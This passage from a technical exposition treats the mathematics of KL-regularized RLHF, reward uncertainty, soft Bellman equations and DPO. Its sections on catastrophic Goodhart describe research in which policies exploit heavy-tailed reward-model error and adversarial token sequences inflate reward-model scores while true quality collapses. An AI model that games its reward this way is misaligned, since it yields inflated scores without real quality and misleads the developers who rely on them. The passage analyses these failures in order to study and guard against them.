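A single low-scoring ensemble member has great influence under the pessimistic rule. The target multiplies D's reference probability by $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, which is one over the ensemble's average of $e^{-r/\beta}$. If one member in five gives a score of 0, that average is above 1/5, so the factor is below 5 at every β. Using the mean score instead would give a factor of $e^8$, or about 2,981, at β = 0.5. The pessimistic rule never sets the reward below the lowest score, but the variance penalty can. At β = 0.25, it would give D a reward of −4.

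The minimum does best here because the one model that disagrees happens to be right. If D really were worth 5, all the cautious rules would give up most of its benefit. They also cannot correct errors that all members share. If each of the five models scored D at 4, as in the original example, the variance would be 0 and every rule would return 4. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites earlier findings that ensemble members do share failures, and that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

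The adversary's coefficient η need not equal the penalty strength β. The penalty strength controls how strongly training discourages moving away from the reference model, whereas η reflects how far the developer trusts the estimated distribution of rewards. The paper sets them equal for simplicity, so weakening the KL penalty also makes the effective rewards more cautious. In the example, with β = 0.5, the target answers D 1.2% of the time when η = 0.5 and 33% of the time when η = 2. A well-calibrated ensemble could justify a large η even when β is small.

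### When rewards have heavy tails

These formulas all require the averages of exponentials to be finite. In an earlier example, $Z$ was infinite only for small β. If rare rewards are extreme enough, $Z$ is infinite for every β, and the KL penalty then does not limit the proxy reward.

To see this, take a high threshold $t$. Let a policy follow the reference model with probability $1-a$, and otherwise draw from the reference model's responses that score above $t$. Its average reward exceeds the reference model's average $\mu$ by at least $a(t-\mu)$. Since the KL divergence is convex, its divergence is at most $a\log\frac{1}{P(r>t)}$, where $P$ is the probability under the reference model. Raising the average by at least $M$ therefore costs at most

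$$\frac{M}{t-\mu}\,\log\frac{1}{P(r>t)}.$$

If $Z$ is infinite for every β, the tail probability cannot shrink exponentially. For any $s>0$, there are arbitrarily high thresholds $t$ with $P(r>t)>e^{-st}$. At those thresholds the cost is below roughly $Ms$, which we can make as small as we like by choosing a small $s$.

Suppose $P(r>t)=1/t^2$ for $t\ge 1$. Giving responses with rewards above 1,000 an extra probability of 0.5% raises the average reward by 10, with a KL divergence of at most 0.07. Raising the average by the same amount using responses with rewards above a million gives a KL divergence of at most 0.00014. If instead $P(r>t)=e^{-t}$, any policy that raises the average by 10 has a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

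Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every $s>0$, $e^{st}P(r>t)$ goes to infinity as $t$ grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the reference. If the reward is light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

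Combining these gives their main result, which applies when the proxy reward is the sum of a light-tailed true quality $V$ and a heavy-tailed error $X$. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the average proxy reward can still go to infinity, while the average quality approaches a level no higher than the reference model's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

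They also prove a hopeful counterpart. If error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to 0. The tilting formula explains why. Where the averages are finite, independence lets $Z$ split into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(V+X)/\beta}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

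The target's distribution of quality is then the same as if the reward had no error, although normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ to the KL divergence and inflates the proxy reward.

The four-response example doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Its rewards are bounded, so they are not heavy-tailed, and its error is not independent of quality, because the only overrated response is a bad one. That dependence is enough to lower the true reward to 0.11. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice, so finding light tails doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe.

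The catastrophe is also less certain than the theorem may suggest. A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and can be "heavy-tailed" only over a wide range. The harmful low-divergence policies are one family among many that score well, and training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. Capping the reward rules out unlimited gains, though a cap of 4 would not have helped with D.

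### How heavy the tails of reward models are

The theorem concerns the rewards of responses drawn from the reference model. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed in most tests. An adversarial search found token sequences with higher scores, but they were extremely improbable. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

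Later measurements on ordinary text mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave to a small Llama model's work on competition mathematics problems. In nine randomly chosen cases, the whole distribution was skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% closely followed a normal curve. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible one-token response to a prompt and found a long right tail in all the reward models it tested. This shows skewness, but the measurement counts all tokens equally, whereas the theorem weights each response by its reference probability.

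Estimates of tail weight are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, used a toxicity classifier's scores to estimate the tail index, which is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. Fitting scores confined between 0 and 1 also gave misleading estimates of about 0.9 to 1.2 for four language models. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale and refitted the extreme tail, the estimates lay between −0.18 and 0. Zhou did not test reward models, but the same problems of sample size and bounded scores apply to them.

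"Heavy tail" also has more than one meaning. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. The method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and selects responses more cautiously when it is heavy. We can infer little from its results about catastrophic Goodhart, which requires rare and extreme rewards.

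Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, gave the proxy reward heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but exaggerates the extremes. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the transformed scores, with a KL penalty whose coefficient is β. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The transformation also enlarges every score above 1 relative to β, so part of the collapse may reflect a weaker penalty. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead gave a similar pattern.

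In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack Skywork-Reward-V2 with sequences of tokens that need not make sense. Under a KL penalty, Skywork-Reward-V2's scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a separate reward model's scores eventually declined. The theorem's condition concerns the reference model's responses, so a heavy tail in the policy's responses during the attack doesn't establish it. The experiment does show that a reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can still be exploited.

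### Testing explicitly risk-averse methods

Two methods from 2026 apply the entropic risk measure directly. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use it to choose among a fixed set of candidate responses without retraining the model. The uncertain quantity is how satisfied a randomly chosen person would be, so the method is averse to disagreement between people. It picks the candidate with the highest entropic value. A variant called DARC-ε considers all candidates within ε of that value and takes the least controversial. (Their β is the inverse of η here, so a larger value means more caution.)

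Zou and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, using one group of raters to select responses and another to judge them. The baseline chooses the response with the highest estimated average.

| | Average rating | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Average on the worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
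| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

DARC-ε improved ratings most on the prompts where people disagreed most. In the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement, it raised the average rating by 0.13 and tied with the baseline on 80 of 100 prompts. In the fifth with the most disagreement, it raised the average rating by 1.04, beating the baseline on 51 prompts, tying on 45 and losing on 4.

The rise in the average rating is surprising, since a risk-averse rule should give up some average quality for safety. A plausible explanation is that the estimated averages were noisy. A candidate with widely varying ratings is more likely to get the highest estimate by luck, and penalizing the variation corrects for this. In automated tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the average reward did fall, as expected. On MT-Bench, it fell from 4.53 to 4.46, while the reward's sensitivity to changes of style, used as a substitute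 for disagreement, fell from 6.50 to 5.41. This sensitivity had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, so it is useful for finding contentious prompts but misses many of them.

Disagreement also differs from ignorance, because more data can show whether D is good but won't make people with different tastes agree. If 80% of users love an answer and 20% dislike it, a risk-averse rule may choose a bland answer that nobody minds, and whether that is an improvement is a value judgment.

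Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, apply the formula during training, to responses scored on several criteria. Their method first standardizes each criterion's scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. It then combines a response's standardized scores $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ into

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j e^{-kZ_j}\Big)\approx\text{mean}-\frac{k}{2}\,\text{variance}.$$

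All the scores are known, so nothing here is random. The formula scores a response as if an adversary could shift weight toward the criteria on which the response does worst. A response that scores 1 on three criteria and −1 on a fourth has the same mean as one that scores 0.5 on all four, but at $k=2$ the first response's combined score is −0.33, while the second's is 0.5.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each, and evaluated them on HealthBench's 5,000 questions. In the comparison below, GDPO averages the standardized scores, and the strict minimum uses only the worst one. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation over five training runs.

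| Model size | Checkpoint | GDPO | Variance penalty | Strict minimum | RVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Best | 0.178 ± 0.011 | 0.172 ± 0.009 | 0.180 ± 0.008 | 0.180 ± 0.005 |
| 3B | Final | 0.111 ± 0.036 | 0.023 ± 0.025 | 0.136 ± 0.012 | 0.154 ± 0.020 |
| 7B | Best | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.215 ± 0.007 | 0.190 ± 0.013 | 0.214 ± 0.010 |
| 7B | Final | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.160 ± 0.035 | 0.041 ± 0.070 | 0.152 ± 0.040 |
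| 14B | Best | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.222 ± 0.018 | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.254 ± 0.017 |
| 14B | Final | 0.042 ± 0.084 | 0.153 ± 0.080 | 0.157 ± 0.077 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

RVPO's clearest benefit is that it loses less performance late in training. A developer who stops at the best checkpoint gains little from RVPO at 3B and more at the larger sizes. On a tool-calling task with only two criteria, RVPO learned the required format faster than GDPO, but their final accuracy was about the same.

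The method is sensitive to $k$, which rose from 0.5 to 2 during training in these runs. In single runs at 7B, increasing it from 1 to 2 ended with a score of 0, compared with 0.204 for the chosen schedule. Focusing on the worst criterion can also give a faulty judge more influence. When Montero and colleagues flipped half of one criterion's verdicts at random, the strict minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, while RVPO gave it 1.2 times. The flips caused no detectable loss on HealthBench, but random mistakes are a mild test because a policy cannot learn to exploit them.

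## Objectives over many steps: entropy-regularized control and chance in the environment

So far, we have assumed that the model gives one response per prompt and receives one reward. An agent that repairs software or books a trip acts many times, and tools, websites and users respond between its actions, partly at random. Convex duality also applies to these problems, but the result depends on whether the derivation treats the environment's random responses as something the agent can choose.

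### Control as a linear program

The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are the *dynamics* of the environment. For a language model, the state can be the text so far and the action the next token. The first state is drawn from a distribution $\mu_0$. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1.

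A policy's expected reward isn't linear in its probabilities, because early choices affect which later choices arise. It is linear in how often each state and action occur together. Let $d(s,a)$ be that frequency, discounted and scaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. Nachum and Dai write the control problem as

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\ \text{ for every }s.$$

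The constraint requires the agent to occupy each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$ gives the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$.

To derive the dual, attach a price $V(s)$ to each constraint and add the priced constraints to the objective. Collecting the terms that contain $d$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)+\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)\Big].$$

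If any bracket is positive, raising that $d(s,a)$ makes the expression as large as we like. The prices therefore give a finite upper bound only when no bracket is positive, and the lowest such bound is

$$\min_V\,(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\ \text{ for every }s,a.$$

The two programs have the same optimal value. The bracket is zero for every action the best policy uses, so in every state that policy visits, $V(s)$ equals the maximum of the right-hand side over actions. This is the Bellman equation, and the dual variable $V(s)$ is the future reward available from $s$.

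### Soft Bellman equations

Now subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference policy in each state, weighted by how often the agent visits that state. Write $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ for the value of taking action $a$ and then continuing. The terms for state $s$ become

$$d(s)\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)-V(s)\Big],$$

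where $d(s)$ is the frequency of the state. The first two terms in the bracket are the one-prompt RLHF objective with $Q$ in place of the reward, so we already know their maximum. The Bellman equation turns into

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

This *soft* Bellman equation replaces the maximum over actions with a log-average-exponential, but $Q$ still contains an ordinary average over next states. With an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty, the same equation holds without the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Brekelmans and colleagues show that the worst-case reward cut for each action is now its advantage, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which accounts for everything that follows the action.

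Hilbert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov found in the 2000s that some problems of this kind are much easier than ordinary control. Suppose that each action leads to one definite next state, that episodes end, and that γ is 1. With $z(s)=e^{V(s)/\beta}$, the soft Bellman equation becomes

$$z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}\,z(s'),$$

which is linear in $z$, so standard linear algebra solves it. In Todorov's version, the controller chooses the transition probabilities themselves and pays a KL penalty for departing from what the system would do on its own. Kappen treated continuous motion, with the control acting through the same channels as the noise.

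Nachum and Dai derive these duals from a single rule, Fenchel–Rockafellar duality. For convex $f$ and $g$ and a matrix $A$, and under mild conditions,

$$\min_x\,[f(x)+g(Ax)]=\max_y\,[-f^*(-A^{\top}y)-g^*(y)].$$

Here $x$ is the vector of frequencies, $g$ enforces the balance of visits, and $y$ contains the prices. They also apply the rule to a different penalty, the KL divergence between the agent's frequencies $d$ and those in a fixed dataset, $d_{\mathcal D}$. With a coefficient β, the dual is

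$$\min_V\,(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)V(s)+\beta\log\sum_{s,a}d_{\mathcal D}(s,a)\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s)\Big]\Big).$$

This objective has no constraints, and a developer can estimate the outer average from recorded data. The penalty discourages unusual states as well as unusual actions, so its optimum generally differs from that of the per-state penalty.

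Estimating the inner average is harder, because a dataset usually contains only one next state for each recorded action. Nachum and Dai warn that many methods treat this one sample as the full distribution, which biases the result. The bias is toward lucky outcomes, which dominate when the exponential applies to single outcomes instead of their average.

### The trap in conditioning on success

The same preference for luck can arise from a popular way of deriving the soft Bellman equation. *Control as inference* extends the Bayesian reading of RLHF to whole trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in an episode. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step an imaginary "success" event with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Conditioning on success at every step gives

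$$P(\text{trajectory}\mid\text{success})\propto\mu_0(s_1)\prod_t\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)/\beta}.$$

(Levine uses a uniform reference policy and β = 1.) It seems natural to read off how often each action occurs in these successful trajectories and use that as the policy. But conditioning on success also changes the probabilities of what the environment does. Working backward from the last step gives, without discounting,

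$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')/\beta},$$

where the soft Bellman equation has the plain average of $V(s')$.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 0 or 1.8 with equal chance. The gamble pays 0.9 on average. At β = 0.5, its value after conditioning is

$$0.5\,\log\!\big(\tfrac12e^{0}+\tfrac12e^{3.6}\big)\approx1.47.$$

If the reference policy chooses each option half the time, the two derivations give:

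| | Conditioned on success | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sure reward | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the gamble | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Probability of gambling | 72% | 45% |
| Calculated soft value | 1.29 | 0.95 |
| Objective actually attained | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The filter that accepts each trajectory with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$ reproduces the first column. Out of 1,000 trajectories from the reference policy, it accepts about 101 of the 500 that take the sure reward, all 250 winning gambles and 7 of the 250 losing ones. Gambles make up 72% of the accepted trajectories, so a model that imitates these trajectories learns to gamble, even though nearly all the accepted gambles were selected because they won by chance.

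Conditioning raises the chance of winning the gamble from 50% to 97%. Levine explains that the calculation in effect lets the agent control the dynamics and penalizes it for departing from the true ones. The average payoff at 97% is 1.75, and subtracting the penalty of 0.29 gives the conditioned value of 1.47. The same formula is correct in Todorov's problems, where the controller can change the transitions and incurs this penalty for doing so, but an agent that calls a web service has no such control.

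The error is worst when losses are large. If losing gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the conditioned value would fall only from 1.47 to 1.45. A weaker penalty (a smaller β) also makes the error worse. When the gamble's possible rewards are 0 and 1.8, a risk-neutral agent prefers it to the sure reward only if the chance of winning exceeds 56%. After conditioning, the required chance is 44% at β = 2, 18% at β = 0.5 and 0.03% at β = 0.1.

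Letting only the policy vary fixes this. Levine restricts the approximating trajectories to those that the true dynamics would produce, then minimizes their reverse KL to the conditioned trajectories. The transition probabilities cancel from the log-ratio, which leaves expected reward plus entropy and restores the plain average over next states. Policy-gradient training has the same property, because it differentiates only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. In the example, no policy can reach the target set by the filtered trajectories, because none wins the gamble 97% of the time. The policy with the smallest reverse KL to this target gambles 45% of the time. Copying the actions of successful trajectories minimizes the forward KL instead, and the resulting policy gambles 72% of the time. The choice of divergence can therefore change how a method treats luck even when the target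 stays the same.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find the remedy unsatisfying as a justification. The restricted objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of success. If a developer has to maximize the bound because maximizing the probability itself produces risk-seeking behavior, then the probability of success was presumably the wrong goal. This is a reason to start the derivations here from the penalized reward and use the inference view only for calculation.

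### Tokens, tools and users

When a model only appends tokens, the distinction disappears. The text so far and the chosen token determine the next text, so the environment has no randomness to condition on, and Levine notes that the two derivations agree in that case.

The four-response example shows this. Suppose A and D begin with the token "No", B and C begin with "Yes", and a second token decides between the two responses in each pair. At β = 1, the value after "No" is

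$$\log\frac{0.50\,e^{0}+0.01\,e^{4}}{0.51}\approx0.72,$$

and the value after "Yes" is 1. Combining them gives $\log(0.51\,e^{0.72}+0.49\,e)\approx0.87$, the soft value that we found by treating each response as a single action. The best policy starts with "No" 44% of the time and then continues to D 52% of the time, which again gives D a probability of 23%.

Now suppose that a tool supplies the second token, with the same odds that the reference model had. The model controls only the first token:

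| | Model writes the second token | Tool supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Value after "No" | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Value after "Yes" | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of starting with "No" | 44% | 29% |
| Probability of D | 23% | 0.6% |
| Soft value | 0.87 | 0.63 |

Both columns have the same tree of possible texts and the same rewards. The value after "No" falls because the model can no longer make D more likely, and a rare payoff of 4 adds little to a plain average. Using the conditioned formula for the second column would still give the values in the first, and the agent would start with "No" 44% of the time to try for a result that the tool produces once in 51 attempts.

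When an agent talks to users or browses websites, the KL penalty should cover only the tokens that the model wrote. The trained policy and the reference model would face the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel when we compare their trajectories. Including text from users or websites would penalize the model for how it predicts tokens that it didn't choose.

Holding the dynamics fixed makes the objective risk-neutral about chance in the environment, which may still allow too much risk. If an action deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 runs, that possibility lowers its expected reward by only a ten-thousandth of the damage. A developer who wants more caution has to build it into the reward or use a risk-averse criterion.

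### Uncertainty about the environment itself

These derivations assume that the dynamics and rewards are known. An agent that still has to learn them should sometimes try an action just to see what happens. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the usual inference framework ignores the value of doing so.

Their simplest example has $N$ actions. The first is known to pay 1. The second either always pays 2 or always pays −2, with equal prior probability. Each of the others pays slightly less than 1. If there are many rounds, the agent should try the second action once, then keep choosing it if it pays 2 and switch to the first if it doesn't. Soft Q-learning, an algorithm based on the soft Bellman equation, uses only the second action's average payoff, which is 0. With ten actions and β = 0.5, it picks that action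 about 1.5% of the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measured regret, the expected reward lost by not knowing the environment from the start. The best possible strategy loses 1.5 on average. Thompson sampling, which draws a guess about the environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true, loses 2. Soft Q-learning's regret grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

They repair the framework with K-learning, which takes the log-average-exponential over the agent's uncertainty about each action's value. For the second action this gives

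$$0.5\,\log\!\big(\tfrac12e^{4}+\tfrac12e^{-4}\big)\approx1.65,$$

and the agent picks it about 29% of the time. The regret is at most about 2.2, however many actions there are. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action. Its proven regret bound matches the best one known for Thompson sampling, apart from logarithmic factors.

This formula also caused the trap, but it helps here because an agent that discovers a payoff of 2 can collect it in every later round, whereas winning a coin toss doesn't help predict the next toss. The "optimistic" reward of the previous section used the same formula. It did harm there because the reward model scores D at 4 each time, so trying D again never exposes the error.

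DeepSea is a harder test, set on a square grid where the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that moves at random reaches it about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning's learning time rose steeply. Versions with small neural networks gave similar results.

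There is a reasonable defense of the inference view, part of which O'Donoghue and colleagues supply themselves. Its algorithms are easy to implement and work very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. The "probabilities of success" can also be treated merely as calculating devices that describe an algorithm's structure, rather than as anyone's beliefs. On that reading, the soft Bellman equation correctly identifies the best penalized policy for a known environment, and learning about an unknown one is a separate problem. Anyone who defends the view this way has to give up the claim that an entropy bonus by itself provides good exploration.

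### Robustness to changed dynamics

An agent may also meet an environment that differs from the one it trained in. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an entropy bonus gives some protection, provided that training uses a more pessimistic reward. For episodes of $T$ steps and positive rewards, that reward is

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+H(s'\mid s,a),$$

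where $H$ is the entropy of the next state, which must be finite. Let $J(\pi;P,r)$ be the expected total reward plus the policy's entropy, with a coefficient of 1. Then every environment $\tilde P$ in a certain set satisfies

$$J(\pi;\tilde P,r)\ge T\,e^{J(\pi;P,\bar r)}.$$

The set limits the average change along the policy's trajectories, so an adversary may change a few transitions a lot or many transitions slightly. With discrete actions, this limit is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode.

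A one-step example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose a tool works 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in use, and the agent gets a reward of 2 when it works and 1 when it fails. Because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, the log of the average reward in use is at least the average log reward in training, 0.62, minus the KL divergence of the training probabilities from those in use, 0.37. This guarantees an average reward in use of at least $e^{0.26}\approx1.29$, and the actual average is 1.5. Changing the dynamics thus has the same effect as subtracting an amount from the log reward, and the entropy bonus already protects against some subtractions of this kind.

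The pessimistic reward is a serious limitation. Computing it requires knowing how random each transition is, unless all transitions are equally random. Even when they are, an agent trained on an ordinary reward $r$ gets a guarantee for a reward proportional to $e^{Tr}$, which greatly exaggerates the best outcomes. Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the guarantee extends to the sets of environments normally used in robust control.

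Their experiments on simulated robots are more encouraging. In one task, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm then looked for the most damaging shift of the hole. Agents with and without an entropy bonus both succeeded nearly always after small shifts. Only the agent with the bonus succeeded at shifts of 1.5 to 2 centimeters, and both failed at larger ones. In another task, a robot pushed a puck that the researchers moved mid-episode, and only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood large disturbances. When the masses of objects changed, agents with a large coefficient also did about as well as two methods designed for robustness.

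A likely reason is that the entropy bonus trains an agent to do a task in several ways. When a new obstacle blocked the puck's usual path, some of the entropy-trained agent's other routes still worked, while the standard agent collided almost every time. But the main comparisons were between soft actor-critic and TD3, which differ in more than the entropy bonus. A language model that can complete a task in several ways might benefit similarly, though these experiments don't test that.

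The paper also reports robustness to changed rewards on four control tasks, but that test is nearly circular because its worst-case reward is $r-\log\pi$, whose average is the entropy-regularized objective. The agents trained on this objective scored higher on it than the agents that were not.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties over many steps

Brekelmans and colleagues' correction to Eysenbach and Levine's conclusion about reward robustness depended on a constant, $\beta\log n$ for $n$ actions. An agent with an entropy bonus receives that constant at every step. With four actions, ten steps, no rewards and no discounting, its entropy-regularized value is 6.9 at β = 0.5. Its value under the KL penalty is 0, as it should be if the value is used as a guarantee about rewards.

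If every policy acts for the same number of steps, the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Language models choose when to stop. For them,

$$\text{entropy of the response}=(\log n)\times\text{average length}-\text{KL from the uniform token policy},$$

so an entropy bonus includes a payment for length. At β = 0.01, a thousand extra tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 each add 5 to the objective. Extra tokens that follow the reference model add nothing under a KL penalty. This may help explain why Llama's responses more than doubled in length when Xiao and colleagues replaced part of the KL penalty with an entropy bonus.

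### Hidden goals

Chance can also come from the goal itself. In their 2019 paper, Eysenbach and Levine note that people and many animals choose options in proportion to their payoffs, even though always choosing the best option would earn more. They describe a problem in which randomizing is optimal. An agent knows only the probability $p(\tau)$ that each trajectory $\tau$ is the one that will succeed. It keeps trying with the same policy until it succeeds, as a doctor might try treatments until the patient recovers.

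If $\tau$ is the right trajectory, the expected number of attempts is $1/\pi(\tau)$, so the agent should minimize $\sum_\tau p(\tau)/\pi(\tau)$. At the optimum, $p(\tau)/\pi(\tau)^2$ is the same for every trajectory, which gives

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\sqrt{p(\tau)}.$$

The policy that minimizes the expected number of attempts also maximizes reward plus entropy when the reward is $\tfrac12\log p(\tau)$ and the entropy coefficient is 1. For example, if a cookie is in the left jar with probability 80% and in the right jar otherwise, the agent should look left two thirds of the time, which takes 1.8 attempts on average. Looking left 80% of the time takes 2 attempts on average, and an agent that always looks left never finds the cookie if it is in the right jar.

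The two objectives have the same optimum but rank other policies differently. The entropy-regularized objective is higher for a policy that always looks left (−0.11) than for one that looks right 99% of the time (−0.74), even though the expected number of attempts is infinite for the first policy and about 80 for the second.

The equivalence also requires that some policy can produce the square-root distribution, which random dynamics may prevent. The reward must also encode the agent's beliefs in this particular way. Eysenbach and Levine tested the equivalence on ten random problems with five options each, using the prescribed reward with added noise. The agents converged to the smallest possible number of attempts. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that ordinary rewards have the required form.

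The most restrictive assumption is that the agent forgets its failures. An agent with a memory would look in the left jar first, then the right, and would need only 1.2 attempts on average. But the assumption fits a developer who draws independent answers from a language model until a checker accepts one.

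## Recovering the reward implied by preference optimization

Every derivation so far has started from a reward and found the best policy for it. Preference optimization uses the same formula in the opposite direction. It trains a policy directly on comparisons between responses, and the formula then gives the reward that the policy has implicitly fitted. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO, which needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

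### From the tilted optimum to a loss

The target distribution multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

For a language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels:

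$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

The last step puts the policy being trained, π, in place of the unknown $p^*$ and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the policy's *implicit reward*. With winners $y_w$ and losers $y_l$, the DPO loss is the average of

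$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big).$$

We can check this on the four-response example. At β = 1, the target gives D 23 times its reference probability and B 1.14 times. The logarithms of these ratios are 3.13 and 0.13, so the implicit rewards differ by 3. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers D to B is therefore 95%, the same as under the proxy rewards.

Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w))$. The sigmoid is about 5% when the policy ranks a pair correctly by a reward gap of 3, and about 95% when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

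### What the implicit reward contains

DPO recovers a reward only up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every set of rewards that differ only in this constant includes one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting the soft value from the reward gives this form.

The implicit reward has the same formula as the adversary's worst-case perturbation, so the reward that DPO fits is exactly the worst-case reduction in reward for the resulting policy. Subtracting the soft value also removes all information about whether a prompt has good answers, so implicit rewards can be compared only between answers to the same prompt.

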